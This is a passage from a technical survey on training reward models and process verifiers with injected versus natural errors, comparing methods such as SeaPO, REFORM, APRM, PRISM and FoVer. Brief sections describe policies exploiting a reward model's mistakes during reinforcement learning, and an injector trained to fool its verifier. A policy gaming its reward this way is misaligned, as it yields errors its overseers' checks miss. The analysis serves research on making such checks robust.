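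| Training pairs | Part trained | Five categories | VL-RewardBench, all | Without shared examples | Hallucination only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word swapped | One layer | 57.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 | 78.1 |
| Captions with mixed edits | One layer | 58.4 | 67.9 | – | 76.9 |
| RLAIF-V | One layer | 54.4 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 73.7 |
| RLAIF-V | Whole network | 61.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 | – |

Models trained on the edited captions still do better than those trained on RLAIF-V, even on the hallucination pairs that RLAIF-V was designed for. The edited captions are also longer, so the models trained on them saw more than twice as many tokens. Training the whole network on RLAIF-V puts it ahead on the five categories and narrows the gap on VL-RewardBench. The advantage of edited captions may therefore apply mainly to reward models trained with very little compute.

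The five categories leave out safety and bias, where length distorts the results. On these, Li and colleagues report scores of 99.8% for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on edited captions and 18.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model tends to favour short answers and the larger one long answers, although two thirds of the edits don't change a caption's length. The cause may be that training takes eight pairs at a time and compares every correct caption with every edited one, so seven eighths of the comparisons are between captions of different pictures, which can differ in length.

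### Choosing among sixteen captions

Li and colleagues also tested whether their reward models could pick accurate captions. Two policies wrote 16 captions for each picture in two sets, and a program checked whether the selected caption mentioned an object that was not in the picture. The table shows the published results averaged over both policies and both sets.

| How the caption was chosen | Captions with a missing object |
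|---|---|
| No choice: one caption, always using the most probable next token | 37% |
| Random choice from 16 | 39% |
| Reward model trained on edited captions | 40% |
| Reward model trained on the policies' own errors | 32% |
| Best possible choice | 8% |

The reward model trained on edited captions did no better than chance. The one that helped was trained on 3,462 pairs of the policies' own outputs, only about 1,000 of them captions, which automatic checks had sorted into correct and wrong. The same program labelled the training captions and scored the test, so the improvement may be partly specific to that program. However, the improvement did extend to unfamiliar data. When one of the sets was left out of training, the rate of missing objects on it still fell by 4.1 points.

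The order was reversed on VL-RewardBench, where the reward model trained on the policies' own errors scored 61.5% and the one trained on edited captions scored 67.9%. A benchmark score can therefore be a poor predictor of which reward model will choose better answers. Liu and colleagues report that their reweighting method improves results on three benchmarks, but they did not test it in policy training, so those gains are limited evidence that it would help there.

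Two further tests suggest that an injection signature does not explain the failure on captions. When Li and colleagues planted captions with a single error among the 16, every reward model ranked the original above its flawed copy at least 93% of the time. They then made control edits that kept the caption true. The 2-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original in 51.2% of these cases and the 8-billion-parameter one in only 29.1%, so neither was penalising captions just for being edited. A judge that scored captions by their probability preferred the original 91% of the time.

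The problem seems to be that the penalty for an error is too small. A planted error lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of the scores among the 16 captions. If the scores are normally distributed and a natural error lowers the score as much as a planted one, a caption without an error scores higher than a different caption with one with probability Φ(d/√2), where d is the penalty in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 58% for d = 0.3 and 78% for d = 1.1. A reward model can detect nearly every edit and still choose badly, because other differences between the captions outweigh the error.

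The kind of injected error made some difference. Li and colleagues used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture, to sort the edits. They trained one reward model on edits that CLIP could detect and another on edits that it could not. The two reward models scored almost the same on the five categories, 60.3% and 59.7%. But the one trained on detectable edits did better on hallucination, 78.4% against 72.0%, and it chose captions with missing objects 3.8 points less often than the reward model in the table. That rate is still roughly the same as for a single caption written without selection. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, so it missed many of the "undetectable" edits because they came late in the caption.

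The edited captions looked more useful on hard questions about pictures, but most of the accuracy gain didn't require injected errors. When the larger policy answered each question 16 times, taking its most frequent answer gave 66.8% accuracy, while choosing with the 2-billion-parameter reward model gave 77.6%. An untrained model of the same size reached 76.0% by picking the answer it found most probable.

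### Training the policy on flawed answers

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on good and bad answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy's own probabilities take the place of a reward,

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the policy during training, π₀ is the policy before training, and β sets the scale. Training raises this value for the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one. KTO, a related method, uses the same ratio but takes single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs.

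Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) mostly use KTO in *SeaPO*. They have the policy rewrite the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with 64,000 prompts, to contain factual or calculation errors, logical errors, or invented information, and use the results as negatives. For comparison, they train the same policy with UltraFeedback's own dispreferred answers as negatives. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on seven tests rose from 64.3 to 65.7 with the original negatives and to 70.2 with the injected errors. With Llama-3-8B, it rose from 57.3 to 58.4 with the original negatives and to 60.9 with the injected errors.

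Much of this improvement is in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that supplies two of the seven scores. Without those two scores, SeaPO raises the average of Qwen2.5-7B from 69.7 to 72.0 but lowers that of Llama-3-8B from 62.6 to 61.0. This version of TruthfulQA measures which of several given statements the policy gives the highest probability. A better score shows that the policy is better at recognising false statements, but it may not write fewer of them.

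As with CriticGPT, the benefit may come from more reliable labels, because many of UltraFeedback's dispreferred answers may contain no clear error. A language model judge found logical errors in 11,249 of them, compared with 45,815 of the rewritten answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that injected errors are better than natural ones.

The quality of the model that injected the errors also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B's average was only 66.4 when a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the errors, but 71.0 when a 72-billion-parameter model did, slightly higher than with Qwen2.5-7B's own rewrites.

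### How many errors should a bad answer contain?

Rao and colleagues varied the amount of error from "Minor" (few errors) to "Critical" (almost entirely wrong) but did not specify the type. The table also lists the ratings that a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, gave the flawed answers. The judge rated UltraFeedback's own dispreferred answers 6.87.

| Amount of error | Judge's rating of the flawed answers | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA (single choice) | Average of seven scores |
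|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 |
| Minor | 7.30 | 57.3 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 66.4 |
| Moderate | 7.05 | 56.7 | 67.6 | 52.3 | 67.4 |
| Major | 6.51 | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Critical | 3.46 | 53.3 | 62.1 | 45.7 | 64.4 |

"Major" errors gave the best average, and "Critical" errors gave almost no improvement. The order stays the same without TruthfulQA, although the differences between the first three levels shrink to about half a point each. But "Minor" errors were best on MATH, and GSM8K scores fell at every level.

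The training loss may explain why both extremes could teach little. Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so every pair starts with a margin of 0. Suppose the flawed answer in a DPO pair differs from the good one in 100 tokens, and training lowers the log probability of each by 0.4 relative to π₀. With β = 0.1, the margin is already 4, and the factor that scales further updates has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018. The policy can do this by making nonsense in general slightly less likely, without learning what is wrong with any particular statement.

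If only one token differs, the same change gives a margin of 0.04, and the factor stays at 0.49. The pair still has an effect, but nearly all of it is on that one token. KTO has a further problem with such answers because it labels the whole text as bad, although most of it is correct. A light edit is also more likely to leave the answer true. The judge rated answers with minor errors higher than UltraFeedback's dispreferred answers, so it may have missed many of the errors, or some of the edits may not have introduced any.

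Rao and colleagues conclude that the errors need to be recognisable and the answers otherwise reasonable. But their levels describe how many errors an answer contains, not how hard each error is to find, so the experiment doesn't show how subtle each error should be.

### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Injectors usually choose errors without knowing which ones the reward model would miss. REFORM, the method in Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, uses the reward model to find its own blind spots. It writes new answers instead of editing existing ones:

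1. Train a reward model on preference pairs, and train a second policy on the same pairs with the preferences reversed, so that it tends to write bad answers.
2. Let this policy propose several likely next tokens, and choose the one that maximises r + α log π⁻. Here r is the reward for the text so far, π⁻ is the probability under the reversed policy, and α controls how much fluency counts.
3. Keep the finished answer if the reward model scores it above the original preferred answer.
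4. Do the opposite with a normal policy to find good answers that the reward model scores too low.
5. Add the misranked answers to the training data with the correct preference and retrain the reward model.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of pairs that the reward model already separated most clearly, citing earlier evidence that such pairs strongly influence training. They added two new answers for each pair, which increased the size of the training sets by 10%.

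The data concern harmful and harmless answers, not factual errors. On average, the retrained reward models were more robust to padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, a difference of three and nine pairs out of 512. The language model Gemini also rated answers slightly less harmful when the retrained reward model had selected them from 16 candidates or had been used to train the policy that wrote them.

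This kind of search would produce hard negatives by design if applied to factual errors, but its labels would be less certain. REFORM assumes that a policy trained to write bad answers still writes them when the search pushes it towards a high reward. If the search finds a good answer instead, the retrained reward model learns to reject it.

### Stronger optimisation

Choosing among 16 answers gives little opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning gives much more, because it keeps changing the policy in whatever way raises the reward. Developers can detect this exploitation only with a measure that the policy isn't trained on, such as accuracy against known answers.

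Fanconi and colleagues come closest to such a test. The next table shows the GSM8K accuracy of three policies after training with the researchers' learned rewards. They compare this training with imitation of the expert solutions and with training on a reward that checks the final answer directly.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert solutions | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |
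| Learned reward at the last token | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| Learned reward every 15 tokens | 78.8% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Learned reward at every token | 38.4% | 64.6% | 89.6% |
| Check of the final answer | 89.0% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

All three policies came within about 3 points of those trained with known answers when the reward was given at the last token. When the reward was given at every token, Qwen2.5-7B did far worse than after simple imitation. The same reward model still raised accuracy by 17 points when it selected from 16 of that policy's answers, so a reward can be useful for selection but harmful in training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder questions from many subjects, the learned reward sometimes kept rising without a lasting gain in accuracy.

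All of these reward models learned from both injected and natural errors, so the results don't show which kind caused the success or the collapse. The reward model also gets three updates for every policy update, which limits how far the policy can exploit any one mistake in the reward model. Fanconi and colleagues kept the version of each policy with the best accuracy on validation problems, which would hide a later decline.

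The other experiments applied less optimization pressure or lacked a comparable check. Li and colleagues trained a policy with one round of DPO on pairs of its own answers. The share of captions with a missing object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when the reward model trained on edited captions chose the pairs, and to 41.2% when the pairs were random. Part of the difference between these two results may be due to length, since only the policy trained on the reward model's pairs wrote shorter captions. Pathmanathan and Huang stopped their reinforcement learning early and relied on another language model to judge the results.

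None of these studies trained a policy for long against a fixed reward model built mainly from injected errors while tracking the policy's true accuracy. Such training could lead the policy to make kinds of errors that were never injected and that the reward model never learned to penalise.

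## What brings training errors closer to natural ones?

Developers can make injected errors more natural, or collect natural errors and look for a way to label them with little effort. An injected error may differ from a natural one in the kind of mistake, its wording or the surrounding solution, and most remedies address only some of these differences.

### Writing errors into the policy's own solutions

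In *StructReward*, from August 2026, a stronger model rewrites one step in the policy's own correct solutions to introduce an error, so the text around the error is the policy's. The method trains the policy itself, rather than a separate verifier, to detect the error, locate the altered step and choose the correct version when it sees both.

With the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B, the full method raised the average score on four benchmarks from 60.3 to 64.4. Without the rewritten solutions, the average was 63.0, or 1.4 points lower, and scores fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Without a second set of exercises, in which the policy judges its own unedited answers, the average was 63.5. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so some of these differences could be chance. No version of the method injects errors into solutions from other sources, so the comparison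 also doesn't show that the policy's own solutions are a better starting point.

The labels are not fully reliable, because the program that checks the rewritten solutions doesn't test whether the new step is wrong. The original solution may also contain a natural error, since the method selects solutions by their final answer.

Even a perfectly checked injected error would occur at a step that the policy had just got right. Wu and colleagues' models recognised injected errors at such steps but still missed many of their own errors, so a realistic context may not be enough to make injected errors resemble natural ones.

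### Training the injector against the verifier

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train the injector as well. Their method, APRM, uses two models built on Llama-3.1-8B. The first, called the generator, rewrites a correct step from a reference solution in the MATH dataset. The second is the PRM, which judges the rewritten step. The generator receives a reward of

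- +1 if the step is wrong and the PRM accepts it;
- 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it;
- −1 if the step is still correct.

The PRM receives +1 for a right judgement and −1 for a wrong one. The PRM and the generator take turns training, with five updates for one while the other stays fixed. Half of the reasoning steps used to train the PRM are unedited, and half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM doesn't forget older errors.

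Each model maximises

U − τ KL(π‖π₀) + c H(π),

where U is its expected reward, π the model during training and π₀ the model before training. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, which discourages strange text. The entropy H measures the variety of its output, which discourages the generator from repeating one successful trick. The constants τ and c set the weight of each term.

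This game discourages the generator from leaving signatures that mark its errors as injected. If the PRM rejects steps because of a phrase the generator overuses, the generator gets more reward by dropping the phrase. OpenAI's contractors did something similar by hand when they checked the bugs they had inserted against an existing critic. However, the game rewards errors that the PRM misses, and these are not necessarily errors that a policy makes.

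One published example shows how the errors change. It uses a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd numbers on the die double; if it is even, all even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2.

- After 500 training steps, the generator miscounts the odd faces.
- After 1,000, it doubles every number on the die instead of only the odd ones.
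- After 3,000, it correctly finds a probability of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but takes the plain average, 1/4. The first roll is odd with probability 1/3, so the right answer is 2/9.

A student could easily make the last mistake, and a calculator wouldn't catch it.

#### How the program certifies an error

A program that doesn't use a language model decides whether a rewritten step is wrong. It first requires the step to resemble the original in length, meaning and wording, with an edit distance of at most 35%. It then compares the formulas and numbers in the two steps and checks for illegal operations, inconsistent units and theorems used outside their conditions.

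The published description leaves some doubt about how this works in practice. A step appears to count as wrong only if it fails every check, which hardly any step could do. The last two steps in the die example also share almost no wording with the original step printed beside them, so they should have failed the resemblance test.

The generator gets a higher reward for a correct step that the program wrongly labels as an error than for a real error. If the PRM accepts 90% of correct steps and 30% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.9 for a mislabeled correct step and 0.3 for a real error. Training could therefore increase the share of false labels, even if the program rarely mislabels ordinary steps.

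Hard mathematics is also difficult to check by hand. Juneja and colleagues describe a solution that the PRM wrongly accepted even though it applies a test for alternating series to the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n. They rightly object that the signs don't alternate from term to term, but they also say that the series converges conditionally. It diverges, because the terms come in blocks of equal sign and the sum of each block has an absolute value of about 2. They suspect that the PRM misses errors like the misapplied test because the generator has difficulty producing them.

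#### What the PRM gained

Juneja and colleagues tested the PRM by having it guide four language models through five mathematics benchmarks, with up to five candidates for each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the best rival PRM, whose training labels come from a tree search. They also report a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a benchmark unlike the training data.

The gains calculated from the published individual scores are smaller, at 2.3 points on average and 3.1 on JEEBench. The gain on OlympiadBench is 5.2. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, APRM does slightly worse than ReST-MCTS. APRM also beats the "Hard Neg." baseline, apparently a PRM trained on a fixed set of hard negatives, by 3.3 points with one solver and 5.6 with another.

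On a human-labelled part of PRM800K, which contains natural errors, APRM had the best accuracy, precision and recall of the PRMs tested. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH500 after reinforcement learning with APRM's scores as the reward, compared with 83.0% using ReST-MCTS and 80.0% using a check of the final answer. On JEEBench, the figures were 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2%. These reinforcement learning results are stronger evidence that injected errors can help train a policy than the experiments with captions and expert solutions, although they come from one policy and one research group.

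Training took 72 GPU hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS. The larger drawback is instability. Accuracy across three benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 80.9% without the entropy term, and to 79.2% without an optimiser designed for two-player games. ReST-MCTS averages about 81% on the same benchmarks, so removing either component eliminates the method's advantage.

### Moving a real step to the wrong place

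An injector that writes no new text leaves no trace in the wording. Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, takes a later step from the same solution and presents it too early. In the problem about six friends and their tickets, the correct first step is "Each pays 14 + 9 = 23". PRISM could pair it with "200 − 138 = 62 is left" as the dispreferred first step. The statement is true, but the 138 hasn't been calculated yet.

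Premature steps produce many pairs from few labels. Agrawal and colleagues first found about 26,000 pairs in PRM800K in which a correct and a wrong step continue the same partial solution. Adding premature steps brought the total to about 220,000. A solution with T steps contains T(T − 1)/2 combinations of a step and a later one, so a ten-step solution contains 45.

Training began with easy pairs and discarded those in which the existing PRM scored the negative higher than the correct step. The discarded pairs can destabilise training, but they include the convincing errors that hard negatives are meant to supply. The main experiments used 12,000 pairs without premature steps and 132,000 with them.

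Among the errors that models make, a step that comes too early resembles a missing justification, which ProcessBench's annotators counted as an error, and circular reasoning, in which a step relies on its own consequence, but not a wrong calculation. Training on premature steps may also teach a PRM to reject valid shortcuts, since a capable model can often combine three steps into one. Premature steps are also recognizable because they mention quantities that haven't appeared yet or sound like a conclusion.

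The results on PRMBench are consistent with this. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after training with PRISM for each kind of injected fault.

| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| Missing conditions | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| Redundant steps | 49.1 | 53.5 |
| False statements | 71.7 | 73.8 |
| Subtly altered statements | 69.1 | 70.1 |
| Rules from the wrong field | 66.3 | 67.1 |
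| Steps that contradict each other | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| False claims made with confidence | 78.5 | 75.6 |

The PRM improved most on faults in the order of an argument and hardly at all on most others. Overall, it accepted 47.1% of the wrong steps instead of 69.3%, and rejected 12.7% of the correct ones instead of 4.3%.

On the natural errors in ProcessBench, the benefit disappeared. The PRM became stricter but no better at telling faulty solutions from correct ones. Averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, it located the error in 66% of faulty solutions instead of 62%, but accepted only 80% of correct solutions instead of 89%. Its average F1 fell from 73.0 to 72.3.

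A stricter PRM can still be useful, because false acceptances hurt best-of-N more than false rejections do. Agrawal and colleagues report better selection on mathematics and coding problems. They also trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each PRM as the reward. The policy reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K with PRISM and 31.2% with the other PRM, but its accuracy was slightly lower with PRISM on two of the other five benchmarks. The paper doesn't give the policy's accuracy before training, so it is unclear how much either reward helped.

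### Labelling the errors that models make

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools*, keep natural errors and use formal tools to find them. Their method, FoVer, takes solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to two kinds of problem:

- In formal logic, the models write their deductions in symbols, and the solver Z3 checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises.
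- For mathematical word problems, Llama 3.3 70B translates the solutions into the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant. A program then checks each step on the assumption that the other steps are correct.

The second rule clearly labels steps after the first error. In the pen problem, it would mark 12 × 8 = 86 as wrong and 86 − 15 = 71 as correct, so the PRM learns which line needs fixing.

Kamoi and colleagues collected 10,000 solutions for each combination of model and task. Between 13% and 44% of the steps were wrong, and they selected 20,000 steps from each collection, half of them wrong. Each PRM starts from one of the models that wrote the solutions and trains on that model's mistakes, so the logic errors are strictly on-policy.

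Errors in the word problems are less natural. The PRM's input is the translated proof, not the original solution, and the translation model may have introduced the error. The label still fits the translated proof. Isabelle's automatic search can also fail to prove a true step, which then looks wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues report that their PRMs did better than the untrained models at choosing among five candidate answers across 12 reasoning benchmarks, and at finding errors on ProcessBench. They were also competitive with PRMs trained on labels from people or stronger models. This suggests that what PRMs learn from errors in formal tasks transfers to ordinary reasoning, as Chi and Wang also found with injected logic errors. Formal labels also let developers renew the data whenever a new model makes new kinds of mistakes, as long as the task suits a formal tool.

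#### The price of cheaper labels

Monte Carlo rollouts work on any problem with a known final answer, but their labels are much less reliable. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, from January 2026, examines a common version that calls a step correct if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If a model recovers from a wrong step in 10% of its continuations, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the step will probably be labeled correct. With 16 continuations, the chance rises to 81%.

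A correct step can also be labeled incorrect. If the rest of the problem is so hard that only 20% of continuations succeed, all eight sampled continuations fail 17% of the time. Sampling more continuations reduces this second mistake but increases the first, which helps explain why a larger budget doesn't eliminate labeling errors.

Tests with seven models showed that rollout labels agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. The paper improves the rollout labels in two stages. First, a language model identifies continuations that explicitly correct the step, which then no longer count as evidence that the step was right. This raises agreement to between 67% and 71%. Then a PRM trains on the labels, and its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a set threshold. This stage repeats three times, with a lower threshold each time.

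The researchers used the same 128,000 natural solutions throughout. The average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with raw labels, 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. Zheng and colleagues report 56.5 for a PRM built on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but trained on human labels.

The errors in the training solutions stayed the same, so the 27-point gain came from better labels alone. The PRMs that beat Chi and Wang's by 7 to 9 points were trained on rollout labels, so cleaner labels might have widened that gap.

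The second stage is risky because it assumes that few labels are still wrong after the first, although about 30% of them disagree with human judgement. If the PRM is confident that a false step is correct, it replaces a correct label with a wrong one. The results suggest that, at least on these problems, the PRM fixed wrong labels more often than it replaced correct ones.

### Hiding where a negative came from

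Research on search engines has directly tested what happens when a model can recognise the source of its negatives. A retriever scores documents by their relevance to a query. It trains on a relevant document and several hard negatives, usually real documents that a simpler search method ranked highly. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these with documents that a language model wrote. The table shows NDCG@10 averaged over four benchmarks. This score measures how high the relevant documents rank among the first ten results, and its maximum is 100.

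| Negatives used in training | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Random real documents | 62.81 |
| Hard real documents | 64.65 |
| Generated documents, simple prompt | 1.71 |
| Generated documents, one requirement violated | 11.45 |
| Hard real documents and simple generated ones | 63.05 |
| Hard real documents, improved generated ones and a penalty on source cues | 66.55 |

The retriever performed very badly when trained only on generated negatives. Every relevant document was real and every negative was machine-written, so the retriever could separate them by source without considering the query. That cue is useless at test time, when all the documents are real. Preference pairs have the same structure if only the dispreferred answer has passed through an error injector. The injector's traces are probably much weaker, though, because changing one number leaves less evidence than writing a whole document.

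Zhang and colleagues first improved the generated documents by changing the prompt. A language model lists the requirements that the relevant document meets, such as the right person and the right year, then writes a new document that violates only one. It also sees real documents as examples of style. About 24% of the documents generated with the simple prompt fell into clusters containing only generated documents, compared with 3% for the improved prompt. The improved documents still failed when used alone, which shows that careful editing doesn't hide their source.

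They therefore added a penalty to the usual training loss:

λ[(m − 1/6)² − H].

Each query has 15 real negatives and 3 generated ones. After a softmax over the documents' similarities to the query, m is the total share of the generated documents, and H is the entropy of the distribution among those three. The first term pushes m towards 3/18, so that the generated documents seem as relevant as the real ones as a group. H is largest when all three generated documents are equally similar to the query, although Zhang and colleagues say that it spreads them over a range of similarities. The first term therefore probably does more to hide which documents were generated.

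On the TriviaQA benchmark, hard real documents alone gave a score of 56.75. The improved documents without the penalty gave 57.61, the penalty with simple documents gave 57.11, and both together gave 59.02.

A developer could adapt the penalty to reward models by training them to give injected and natural errors similar scores. This would require some natural errors, and it could do harm if the injected errors were easier to spot, since the model would have to score obvious mistakes too highly. Using control edits as preferred answers is a simpler way to stop an answer's source from revealing its label.

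### Realistic errors or certain labels

The table compares the methods.

| Method | Realism of the errors | Certainty of the labels | Main cost | Test on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StructReward* | Policy's own solution, but another model's error | Low: no check that the step is wrong | A strong model for rewriting | No separate test of error detection |
| APRM (Juneja and colleagues) | Errors adapt to the PRM's weaknesses | Moderate: comparison with a reference step | Reference solutions and unstable training | Best of the PRMs tested on part of PRM800K |
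| PRISM (Agrawal and colleagues) | Real wording in the wrong place | Moderate: some early steps are valid shortcuts | Little, given existing step labels | ProcessBench F1 fell from 73.0 to 72.3 |
| FoVer (Kamoi and colleagues) | Natural in logic, partly translated in mathematics | High | Formal tools, and a translator for mathematics | Better than untrained models on ProcessBench |
| Cleaned rollouts (*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling*) | Natural | Low at first, better after cleaning | Eight continuations per step and a judge | ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 to 57.4 |
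| Source penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | Generated, in the style of real documents | Moderate: depends on the generating model | A strong model and some real negatives | Retrieval only |

No method combines natural errors, labels known to be correct, and a wide range of tasks. FoVer comes closest to achieving the first two by using only problems that a formal tool can check.

A rough calculation shows when it pays to accept uncertain labels. Suppose a share ε of natural preference pairs has the two answers the wrong way round, at random. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest at a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 2.9 for 5% wrong labels, 1.4 for 20% and 0.6 for 35%. Injected pairs have certain labels, but a signature of strength a reduces the margin on natural errors from M to M/(1 + a²). The two margins are equal when

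ε = 1/(1 + e^(M/(1 + a²))).

With M = 4, natural pairs are better as long as fewer than 12% of them are wrong for a = 1, 31% for a = 2 and 40% for a = 3. Noisy natural errors are therefore a good substitute for clean injected ones only if the signature is strong.

Real label errors are rarely random, which makes them more harmful than the calculation implies. Labeling steps by rollouts systematically marks wrong steps as correct when the model can recover from them, so a PRM can learn to accept those steps. Adding more data labeled the same way would only reinforce this mistake.

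Developers could train on injected errors first, as He and colleagues did with their bug detectors, then train on the policy's own errors at the end, spending their limited budget for human or formal labels on those.
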